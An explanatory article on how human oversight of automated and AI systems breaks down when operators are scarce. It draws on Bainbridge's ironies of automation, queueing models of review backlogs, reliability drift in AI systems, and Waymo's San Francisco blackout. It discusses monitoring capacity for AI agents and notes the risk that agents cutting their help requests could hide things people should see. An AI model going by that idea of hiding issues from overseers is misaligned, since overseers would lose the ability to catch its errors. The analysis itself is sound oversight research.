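# Human Oversight of Automated Systems When Operators and Maintainers Are Scarce

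## What people do in automated systems, and how they become scarce

People oversee automated systems by approving some of their actions, handling cases the systems cannot, noticing their mistakes and repairing them when they break. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) starts from a 1975 remark by K. S. Bibby and three co-authors that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement. Driverless taxis, web services and AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves need people too. A few people may oversee many machines, which becomes a problem when they are too few, too busy or too out of practice for the work that reaches them.

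### People and machines as one system

A socio-technical system is an organisation viewed as a combination of people and equipment, with results that depend on how well the two fit together. The idea came from research in British coal mines. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London went into the newly nationalised industry in 1949, when productivity was failing to keep pace with mechanisation. Many miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. On the mechanised "longwall" faces, each man had a single task and supervisors coordinated the work. In the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, miners had instead formed small, largely self-managing groups whose members swapped roles and shifts. Trist found low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there.

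The case is weak evidence that group working caused the good results, because it covers one seam with its own roof conditions and was described by a researcher whose theory grew out of it. It does show that the mechanised mines still depended on staff. It also suggests that the division of labour affects how much an absence disrupts work. When a man stays at home, a team whose members can do one another's jobs loses some capacity, but where each man does only one task, work may stop when it reaches his.

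Three of the jobs people do around an automated system are operating, overseeing and maintaining it. An operator helps to run the system while it is working, like the attendant who comes over when a self-service till locks. An overseer checks the system's actions and can stop or correct them, like a pharmacist who looks over the boxes a dispensing robot has picked before the patient gets them. A maintainer repairs and updates the system to keep it working, like the engineer who services a lift. Shoppers notice within a minute when the till attendant is missing. But nobody has to wait when the pharmacist skips the check, and on most days nothing bad happens, just as the lift probably still runs when its engineer is three months late.

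Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar line between a "task layer", where people may use an AI system to do a job, and an "oversight layer", where people monitor that work and intervene in it. They stress that these are roles and that one person can fill several. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is a user of the tool, and becomes an overseer when they notice that it has flagged a healthy scan and overrule it. A hospital that lists the same radiologist as both user and overseer still has only one radiologist's working hours. Gaube and colleagues also require that an overseer, besides being present, understand enough to recognise when to act and have the means to do so.

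### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when they must approve an action before the system takes it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Humans are out of the loop when the system runs without human approval or supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. An in-the-loop weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An on-the-loop weapon selects its own targets, but operators can monitor and halt the engagement. An out-of-the-loop weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

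Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which decision is meant. Some guided missiles count as having a person in the loop because a person chose the target, even though the missiles fly to it by themselves. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* criticizes the many people who use the phrase without specifying the loop, which could be anything from high-level strategy to detailed control. The same problem arises outside weapons. An engineer who approves a software release is in the loop for the release but not for the millions of decisions the software then makes.

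The main difference for staffing is that an in-the-loop system waits when nobody is there, and the people who depend on it soon complain, whereas an on-the-loop system keeps running without its safeguard. Approval work grows with the number of actions, while monitoring work grows with the number of systems and how quickly they change. Taking people out of the loop removes both kinds of work, but someone still has to repair the system.

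### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and inefficient, and therefore tries to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make mistakes, which later become operating problems. More importantly, designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting.

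The tasks that automation leaves to people are seldom the easy ones. In a hypothetical control room, staff handle 100 cases a day, of which 95 take two minutes each and five take 20, for a total of 290 minutes. Automating the 95 short cases removes 95% of the cases but only 190 minutes, or about two-thirds of the work. If a manager then cut staff time by 95%, staff would have less than 15 minutes for the five hardest cases, which take 100 minutes.

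Bainbridge writes that the remaining operators mostly watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. After years of monitoring, a once-skilled operator may be inexperienced again. Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge, which people retrieve easily only if they use it often. They build that knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace this experience.

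Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get it. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time. Something has probably already gone wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that this operator needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

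Monitoring an automated system takes skill, even though it looks easy enough to give to cheaper staff. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), restating Bainbridge, argues that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and could not take over effectively. Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge also held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring is harder still when a computer makes decisions faster, and considers more factors, than any person could. The monitor can then judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement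 was not good enough, it is hard to see why the monitor's judgement should be trusted.

Bainbridge allows for several ways around this problem. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down, so nobody has to take over in a hurry. An aircraft in flight cannot do this. Operators can practise by running the plant by hand for a short time each shift or by using a simulator, although nobody can program a simulator with faults that nobody has thought of. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice through their ordinary work. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that rarely fail and cannot safely stop. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

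In her five-page paper, she reasons from other people's studies; she ran no experiment of her own to test the whole chain. The paper has been influential. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, could also point to later accidents involving the problems she described, which are better support for her argument than the citation count. He judged those problems still unresolved.

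Operators in a fully staffed control room can lose their skills in the way Bainbridge describes, so her argument applies even without a shortage of people. It also gives a reason to distrust headcounts when planning staffing. Automation changes the work as well as reducing it, so last year's ratio of staff to machines is a poor guide to how many people the changed work needs, or which ones.

### When such a system is stable

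A system that relies on people is stable when the backlog of requests, reviews and repairs stays within some limit, even if it rises on a bad day, and when people correct faults before they cause others. If a fan fails in a computer room and a technician replaces it that afternoon, only the fan needs replacing. If nobody replaces it over a hot weekend, the equipment around it may overheat, leaving the technician with six repairs on Monday.

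Both conditions are necessary, because each can hold without the other. An overseer who approves every request unread can keep the queue short while letting errors through. A repair team may catch every dangerous fault on the day it appears and still fall further behind each month on routine servicing, until the neglected servicing starts to cause dangerous faults. A long backlog does not prove instability, since a housing office with a steady two-month wait for repainting is slow but stable.

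### Three shortages and four causes

Automated systems can run short of the people, attention or skill they depend on. People are short when nobody is there to answer a request. Attention is short when the person there has eleven other requests open or has watched a quiet screen for five hours. Skill is short when the person is paying attention but doesn't know what to do.

Shortages of staff, skill and attention need different remedies, so it helps to know which one a team has. Hiring adds staff, but it does little for skill until the newcomers have learned the job, and teaching them takes up their colleagues' time. A better alarm helps a distracted expert more than an alert beginner. The shortages also worsen one another. When two members of a team leave, the others have less attention for each case, and the first thing they drop is often training.

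The most familiar cause of a shortage is slow loss, in which people retire or move on and too few replacements arrive. The postwar mines were losing men to the factories in this way. Loss can also be sudden. A pandemic can leave most of a shift unable to work within days, because people who share a control room infect one another, and no employer can train a substitute in that time.

Managers also cut staff deliberately, to save money or because they regard people as the weak point. Strauch recounts that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which investigators blamed partly on operator error, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge's paper was among those that explained why removing them could make matters worse.

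The fourth cause of scarcity is that machine activity grows while the number of staff stays level. It is easy to miss because nobody leaves and personnel records look normal. It can happen very fast when the machines are software, since starting another hundred copies of a program takes minutes, while training another overseer takes months.

The arithmetic is the same whichever side moves. Say that ten people can each settle 12 requests an hour, or 120 between them, and 90 requests arrive. Their utilisation, the work arriving divided by the work they can do, is 0.75. If three of them leave, capacity falls to 84, utilisation passes 1, and the backlog grows for as long as that lasts. If all ten stay and the company adds 40% more machines of the same kind, 126 requests an hour meet a capacity of 120, and the backlog grows just as surely. (With requests arriving at random, long waits set in well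 before utilisation reaches 1.)

### Why the decline is hard to see

The human reserve of a system is the time and skill its people have beyond what they need on an ordinary day. If a plant needed manual control twice last year, its output on the remaining days would have been the same even if none of its staff had been competent to take over. Managers can therefore learn almost nothing about the reserve from output figures.

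Past training also hides the decline. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Such a plant does well in its first decade, so its managers may reasonably conclude that monitoring is enough. But the plant is relying on operators whose manual experience it can no longer give to new staff. Those operators' skills may be slipping even before they retire, while their job titles and years of service become more impressive.

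Automation can also hide the problems that would call for the reserve. A controller that compensates for a slow leak or a sticking valve keeps the readings steady, so operators see no trend until the fault is too large for the controller to offset. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor what they control for unusual movements. Gradual deterioration is often considered a virtue in human performance, but in a machine it makes faults harder for operators to notice.

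Productivity targets can make all this worse. Gaube and colleagues note that such targets may reward staff for accepting an AI system's outputs quickly when they should question them. An overloaded reviewer who has stopped reading then scores better than a careful one. The organisation chart still shows a named person in charge of oversight, which creates what they call an illusion of control, and that person may take the blame when something goes wrong.

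Managers can measure the reserve only by using it. They can have operators run the process by hand for part of a shift, or give them an unfamiliar fault on a simulator. Both take staff time on days when nothing is wrong, and a shrinking team has little to spare.

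## How a shortage of people makes a system unstable

A team can be dangerously short of people even when it keeps up with its work on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate how long requests will wait as a team shrinks and when the backlog will stop returning to normal. Both depend on what the machines do while they wait, because a broken machine that stands idle causes less trouble than one that keeps running and creates more work.

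### Waiting for a free reviewer

The usual starting point is the M/M/c queue, a model in which c people share one line of requests. The first M means that requests arrive at random, so one arrival does not change the chance of another. The second M means that handling times vary at random, with many short and a few long. Whoever is free takes the next request, and every request stays in line until someone takes it.

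Let λ be the number of requests that arrive each hour and μ the number that one person can settle in an hour. Utilisation is then λ / (cμ), and the mean wait before somebody picks up a request is

mean wait = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that everyone is busy when a request arrives. (The Erlang C formula gives P from the utilisation and the number of people.) The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity in requests per hour. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

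Suppose that 80 requests arrive each hour and a review takes six minutes on average, so that one reviewer can settle ten an hour.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.73 | 24% | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 | 0.80 | 41% | 1.2 minutes |
| 9 | 0.89 | 65% | 3.9 minutes |
| 8 | 1.00 | no stable value | no stable value |

Losing one reviewer from a team of ten triples the mean wait. The tenth reviewer may still look dispensable on a timesheet, because the team is idle for a fifth of its time. Going from eleven reviewers to ten also more than doubles the wait, but a rise from half a minute to 1.2 minutes would probably go unnoticed.

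When requests arrive at random, averaging 80 an hour, eight reviewers who can each settle ten an hour would have to be busy every minute to keep up. They can't be, because sometimes there are no requests to review, and they can't save that idle time for the next rush. Their backlog therefore doesn't settle around any level. Seven reviewers would fall behind by ten requests an hour on average and end an eight-hour shift with about 80 unanswered.

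The mean wait also obscures the long waits. Going from ten reviewers to nine raises the share of requests that wait longer than ten minutes from about one in 70 to about one in eight.

### Answers that come too late

Oversight can fail even when the queue is stable, if people answer after the damage has spread. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for checking what AI agents do while they run, applies the M/M/c formula to requests that agents pass to human operators. It compares the mean wait with the action's reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If an agent posts a wrong price on a shop's website, an employee who sees it within five minutes can correct it at little cost. If nobody sees it until the afternoon, the shop may have 300 orders to honour or cancel.

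In Besanson's main example, an AI agent does a company's purchasing and must get a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more. If the manager doesn't decide within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. This arrangement follows one reading of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems.

The share of requests that get a decision in time is a better test than Besanson's. With a 600-second window, the nine reviewers in the table would pass Besanson's test because their mean wait is under four minutes. Yet one request in eight would still be in line when the time ran out, and about 39% in total would have no decision, because the review itself takes time. With ten reviewers, about 25% would still have no decision in time. These figures assume that late requests stay in line. If the system removes them, the rest wait a little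 less.

In the purchasing example, the order isn't placed until somebody approves it, so there is nothing to undo. The company chose the 600-second deadline, and it loses the purchase if nobody approves the order in time. The window matters more when a human is on the loop, because the system has already acted and the consequences build up while the alert goes unread.

Besanson suggests adding operators, blocking the risky type of action outright, or tightening the rule so that agents ask for help earlier. Tightening the rule could backfire because, as Besanson also points out, a stricter rule produces more requests, and the wait rises steeply when operators are already busy. Asking earlier helps only if it gains more time than the added wait uses up.

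Removing needless requests is safer. Besanson argues that an agent that halves its requests by taking the rules into account when it plans can help a saturated team more than extra staff would. In the example above, cutting requests from 80 an hour to 40 lowers utilisation as much as doubling the team. The arithmetic is sound, but Besanson tested the framework on simulated purchasing, so there is no evidence yet of how much real agents could cut their requests without hiding things people should see.

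### Fleets that share repairers

In the M/M/c queue, requests come from an unlimited supply of customers, so they keep arriving at the same rate however long the line gets. The machine-repair model describes a factory with a fixed number of machines, where a stopped machine cannot break down again until somebody repairs it.

Suppose 100 machines each run for 50 hours on average before a fault, and each repair takes one person four hours. If a repairer is always available, each machine runs for 50 of every 54 hours, so about 93 are running at any time, and repairs occupy a little over seven people on average. With eight repairers, about 89 machines are running, and with seven, about 85.

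With four repairers, only about 50 of the 100 machines are running at a time. Each repair takes one person four hours, so the four together finish one an hour. Over the long run, machines must break at the same rate as people mend them, and it takes 50 running machines to produce one fault an hour. Of the other 50, four are under repair and 46 are waiting, for about 46 hours each.

An M/M/c model of the same factory would predict an endlessly growing backlog, because 100 machines that each fail every 50 hours would produce two faults an hour, and the team can repair only one. The real backlog levels off because broken machines produce no new faults. The system is stable in the narrow sense that its backlog stays within a limit, but half the machines are broken. Buying another 100 machines would not help, because about 50 would still be running and the other 150 would be broken.

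This model is optimistic because it assumes that every fault stops one machine and harms nothing else. Neglected faults can create more work. A delivery robot stalled in a doorway makes no new requests itself, but the robots behind it may. A faulty program can keep running for weeks and put wrong entries into other people's records.

### A backlog that feeds itself

The simplest account of a backlog adds the work that arrives and subtracts the work that people finish. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, a paper on governing AI agents, use it for human review:

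next backlog = current backlog + new items − items reviewed

with zero as the minimum. They count an increase in what the agents are able to do as new review work. If an agent gains access to a payment system, somebody ought to look at that change even before the agent has paid anyone. They conclude that review capacity has to grow along with the agents' powers, or the powers have to grow more slowly. Their formal condition is that average arrivals must not exceed capacity. With random arrivals that is slightly too generous, as the eight reviewers who could just match their workload showed.

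In Romanchuk and Bondar's equation old items do no harm while they wait. One more term changes that:

next backlog = B + a + bB − K

B is the current backlog, a is the number of new problems each week, K is the number staff can fix, and b is the number of further problems each neglected one causes per week. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

Suppose 80 new problems arise each week (a), each problem in the backlog causes an average of 0.2 more per week (b), and staff can fix 100 per week (K). The tipping point is then a backlog of (K − a) / b, or 100, at which the 80 new problems and the 20 caused by neglected ones exactly fill the staff's week. A backlog of 90 falls to 88, then to about 86, and is gone after 13 weeks. A backlog of 110 rises to 112, then to about 114, and passes 200 in the same time. In either case, staff would see only a small change in the first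 two weeks.

If the company now cuts capacity to 90, the tipping point falls from 100 to 50, so a 10% cut in capacity halves the backlog that the team can recover from. Suppose the backlog stood at 60 on the day of the cut. Under the old staffing it would have fallen to 52 in the next week, but it rises to 62 instead. If managers restore the old staffing after eight weeks, the backlog is about 93 and will slowly shrink. After nine weeks it is about 102, and the old staffing can no longer reduce it. Managers would then need to bring in extra people for a while or switch off some of the machines.

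The backlog can pass the tipping point without a cut in capacity. With capacity still at 100 and a backlog of 60, one week with 50 extra problems brings the backlog to 102. Reducing the harm done by waiting items can be as useful as hiring. If b falls to 0.1, perhaps because staff isolate a faulty machine as soon as they find it, the tipping point rises to 200.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team of people and AI agents with a similar feedback loop. The agents refer some of their work to developers, and they do so more often as unfixed problems build up in the code. These extra referrals depend on the state of the code, not on the length of the line as in the backlog equation, so the simulation supports the idea of feedback but gives no estimate of b. A real b would also change over time. It might be near zero for cosmetic faults and jump when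 one neglected fault disables something that many others rely on.

### When AI help shortens the line

An overstretched team may turn to AI for help. Whether this relieves the queue depends on how much human time each task still takes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that does some tasks by hand and lets an AI system draft the others. A person reviews each draft, but some errors get past the review and return later as rework. On average, an AI-assisted task takes

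review time + (share of drafts that need rework × rework time)

of human attention. AI lightens the team's load only if this total is less than the time needed to do the task by hand.

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, while reviewing an AI draft takes 10 and reworking one takes 40. If 20% of drafts need rework, the human time per task is 10 + 0.2 × 40, or 18 minutes, and the team saves 12. If 60% need it, the time is 34 minutes and the team would be faster without the AI. The AI saves the team time only if fewer than half the drafts need rework, however fast it writes them.

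A team that is already overloaded must also give the AI enough of the work. For example, if ten people receive 24 of these tasks an hour and each takes 30 minutes by hand, 12 hours of work arrive every hour, two more than they can do. If the AI saves 12 minutes a task, they need to use it on more than ten of the 24 to make the queue stable. A trial on five tasks would help but leave them overloaded. If a task takes 34 minutes with the AI, each one they give it makes the overload worse.

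Waits can also lengthen when the average human time falls. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as a single server, for which a classical result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the mean wait as

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v) / 2] × mean handling time

where ρ is utilisation and v measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). AI help can lower the first and last of these factors while it raises the middle one. Most drafts need a quick look, but the occasional bad one blocks the line for hours.

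In one of their examples, manual work takes an hour with little variation (v = 0.10). The AI route averages 51 minutes, with a half-hour review for every draft and long rework for 15% of them, and its v is 1.25. When 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it gives about five hours by hand and three with AI. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. AI help is thus most useful to a team close to overload, and it may lengthen waits for a team with time to spare. They call this effect the "variance wedge".

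Bartolucci and Vivo also let reviewers decide which drafts to check. Checking one draft delays every draft behind it, so in busy periods reviewers skip drafts they would otherwise have read. In one of their simulations, when the mix of drafts became riskier, the chance of error at which reviewers would check a draft rose from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would be reviewed before the change but not after it. Reviewers who are neither lazy nor tired can therefore check less when more drafts are bad, because they are weighing the harm from errors against the harm from delay.

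Skimming often fails to save time. In the 18-minute example, cutting the review from ten minutes to five saves time only if the share of drafts that need rework rises by less than 12.5 percentage points. If that share goes from 20% to 40%, the human time per task rises to 21 minutes. The reviewers may not notice the increase, because the rework comes later or someone else does it. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that if customers or another department absorb the errors, the team's figures will understate the AI's cost.

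They chose their numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure a workplace. They also assume that all tasks suit the AI equally well and that its quality stays fixed. If a team could send the AI only routine tasks, the case for using it would be stronger than the averages suggest. They hold the number of arrivals constant, although they note that people who wait too long may give up or ask again. Repeat requests would have the same effect as b in the backlog example.

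### When the AI becomes less reliable

An AI system's quality can change while the team stays the same. When fraudsters change their methods, for instance, a fraud detection system starts to miss cases with no drop in its confidence. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) calls this reliability drift. In the paper's model, each task arrives with a risk score, and a controller either lets the AI handle the task or sends it to a queue for humans. The AI moves at random between more and less reliable periods.

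The capacity theorem starts from a limit on the expected loss from the AI's errors. For each level of AI reliability, this limit sets a minimum share of tasks that people must review. Multiplying that share by the arrival rate gives the minimum human workload at that level. The required capacity is the average of these workloads, weighted by the share of time spent at each level. If the staff can handle more than this, some policy keeps the queue finite and respects the limit. If they can handle only less, then under any policy either the queue grows without end or the controller lets the AI handle tasks that the limit reserves for people.

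The proof is short. If people have enough capacity, the controller can send them exactly the tasks that the limit requires, and the queue stays finite. If they have too little, even these tasks arrive faster on average than people can finish them.

In Wang and Rachev's simulation, ten tasks arrive each minute and five reviewers can each handle 1.2, for a total capacity of six. The AI is reliable for 20 minutes on average and then drifts for five, so it is reliable 80% of the time. Suppose people must review half the tasks in reliable periods and 90% during drift, which are invented shares. The required capacity is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9, or 5.8 tasks a minute, just within what the team can handle. If each drift lasts ten minutes instead of five, drift takes up a third of the time and the requirement rises to about 6.3. No choice of threshold can then make the system stable, even though the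 number of reviewers and the rate of incoming tasks haven't changed.

Wang and Rachev say the firm must then hire more people or turn tasks away. Under their own formula, it could instead repair the AI faster or make it drift less often.

The theorem concerns long-run averages, so it does not guarantee timely answers. If the 80–20 split stays the same but each drift lasts eight hours, tasks reach the reviewers three a minute faster than they can finish them. By the end of the drift, 1,440 tasks are waiting, which is four hours' work for the whole team. The required capacity is still 5.8 and the queue is still stable, but oversight has failed for any task that needs review within ten minutes.

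Below the capacity limit, the best policy in their model sends fewer tasks to people as the backlog grows. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers behave similarly. The policy also sends more tasks to people when the AI drifts, if the extra risk from drift is assumed to outweigh the extra congestion. In the simulation, this policy's cost was 55% lower than that of a fixed threshold. The cost of a simpler policy based only on the backlog was 54% lower, but it let through nearly twice as many severe errors. The simulation results deserve some caution because the paper multiplies five reviewers by 1.2 tasks and gets 7.5 instead of six, though the theorem does not depend on this error.

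### Bursts, specialists and tired reviewers

The assumption that requests arrive at random is often wrong, because machines that run the same software or stand in the same storm can all need help at once. Suppose the ten reviewers in the earlier example, who handle 80 requests an hour, get 200 extra requests in one minute because of a shared fault. Their spare capacity is 20 requests an hour, so they need about ten hours to catch up. Nine reviewers would need about 20 hours. The surge would hardly change average utilisation over a month. A robotaxi company that plans its remote staff from average demand faces this problem whenever many of its cars get stuck at the same time.

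In the M/M/c queue, any reviewer can also take any request. If the ten reviewers instead form two specialist teams of five, each with half the requests, the mean wait rises from 1.2 minutes to 3.3, because a request can wait for one team while a reviewer on the other is idle. Often the shortage is of a few specialists within a larger team. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore define capacity as the attention of the scarce reviewers, and consider a split between junior and senior staff one of the most important extensions of their model. AI could reduce the workload of junior staff, who do the routine drafting, while overloading senior staff, who must check the drafts.

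Wang and Rachev assume that people's work stays perfect however long the queue becomes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops this assumption for people who supervise AI coding agents. It compares a safeguard that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. In its model, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes the next approval more careless, so the safeguard that asks more often can be less safe. The results come from modelling, not tests on people, so they cannot show when a real reviewer stops reading.

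The capacity theorem implies that people should be sent more tasks when the AI drifts. This is sensible if they judge the last task as well as the first. If fatigue worsens their judgment, some of the extra reviews are of little use, and missed errors may create new work. That is one argument for limiting review load, such as with the cap on reviewers' hours in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) or the rule in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that a system should slow down, pause some agents or add reviewers once people reach their limit.

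## Live operations with few staff: robotaxis, air traffic control and power grids

Robotaxi companies, air traffic controllers and power grid operators run live operations, where events carry on while people decide what to do. Unlike a purchase order, an aircraft on its final approach cannot wait until someone is free to deal with it. All three fields have had to cope with too few people. A robotaxi company was overwhelmed in a single day, US air traffic control has been short of staff for about a decade, and New York's grid operator feared in 2020 that it could lose a whole shift to illness within days.

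### What remote assistants do

A robotaxi drives itself, but it can send a request to a remote assistant when it encounters something it cannot interpret. The assistant, who may be thousands of miles away, looks at what the car's sensors show and sends back advice. Driverless trucks work the same way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of an unusual road closure, where a truck would benefit from a person's judgement. Aurora's assistants cannot steer or brake the truck, which follows their suggestions only if it finds a safe way to do so.

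Waymo runs robotaxis in six US cities. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. An assistant answers one request, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to take the next one from any car. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A smaller US team deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. Assistants may take only the kinds of request they are certified for, so the pool is less flexible than its size suggests.

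For most of a trip, nobody oversees a Waymo car. A person gets involved only when the car sends a request. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, Waymo claims that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. The staffing problem comes from the remaining requests, especially those sent by a car that has stopped in the road.

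### How many cars one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich, two researchers on how people work with robots, estimate it as

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends on it. If a car runs for 21 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one person can serve (21 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 43 cars.

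Those times are invented, but Waymo's published figures give the same ratio. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This is not a measured fan-out, because some of the vehicles are always parked or charging, some of the agents belong to the emergency team, and Waymo has not published how often its cars send requests.

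Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week and has 70 agents on duty at all times, who together work 11,760 hours a week. They can spend at most about a minute and three-quarters on the average ride. They probably spend much less, since a team with no idle time could not answer within seconds.

The fan-out formula also leaves agents no idle time, so it gives a maximum. A company that wanted its agents busy only 80% of the time would give each of them 34 cars instead of 43. Even that number is for an ordinary day, and neglect time can fall sharply when street conditions change. If a power cut made each car send a request every two minutes, one agent could serve only five cars (2.5 / 0.5). Seventy agents could then serve at most 350 cars, and only if they had no other work.

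### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and police officers had to direct traffic. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes a car first requested confirmation of its choice from a person.

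Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the existing congestion. City officials had urged residents to stay off the roads. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. According to Fortune, the pause lasted from Saturday evening to Sunday afternoon.

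On 2 March 2026, the city's supervisors held a hearing about the blackout. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported afterwards that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so this figure may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car by hand, and first responders removed at least two of them. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

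Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge in requests had slowed its replies to both its cars and the hotline for first responders. City officials complained that one reply had taken almost an hour. A firefighter who wants a car moved and the car itself may therefore both be waiting for the same overloaded company. Giving the hotline its own staff would prevent this, but they would have little to do on most days.

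Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads.

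Koopman's advice is sound, but suspending service does not remove the cars already on the road, which may have to cross several dark junctions before they can park. An early pause works because it stops new trips from adding cars to the queue. It would also have done Waymo little harm compared with what happened, since it had to suspend service later anyway. The hard part is recognising within minutes that a few slow replies are the start of a citywide problem.

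Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, suggested another cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might need to free certain cars first. A system that treats every request separately could send an agent to help a car that has nowhere to go. Smith had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suspected that they could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He made clear that he was speculating about Waymo, but the company later told the supervisors that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

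Waymo's main change was to start sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and was now adapting them to its current scale. It also promised better emergency procedures, more training for hotline staff and wider training for first responders.

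Giving the cars this information raises their neglect time. If a car needs help every 20 minutes during a blackout instead of every two, the same agents can serve about eight times as many cars. The change also removes a human check at a junction where nobody else is controlling traffic. Whether that makes crossing more dangerous depends on how often the agent would have caught a mistake. Agents also make mistakes themselves. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

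### What the companies would not say

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo told him that its number of requests was not a useful measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars usually solve the problem themselves. It also said that publishing the detailed data would help competitors. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because there is no standard way to count sessions. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these shares don't show whether the total rose or fell.

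These are fair objections to ranking the companies by one number, but weaker reasons for withholding the figures from a city that needs to plan for a blackout. A fire department needs to know how many cars might stop at once and how many people could free them, and it can use those figures without comparing the companies' software. SFCTA reported that at the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

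The companies' answers on speed also left out the most important number, the worst-case wait for a person. Markey had asked for average and worst-case times from a car's request until a person began to deal with it. Waymo gave a median one-way signal time of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, and said the average time to get an answer was "a matter of seconds". Neither figure describes a blackout, when a car may wait minutes for a free agent and an extra tenth of a second makes no difference. Much of Markey's report discusses signal delays, which matter more for driving a car remotely than for giving it advice.

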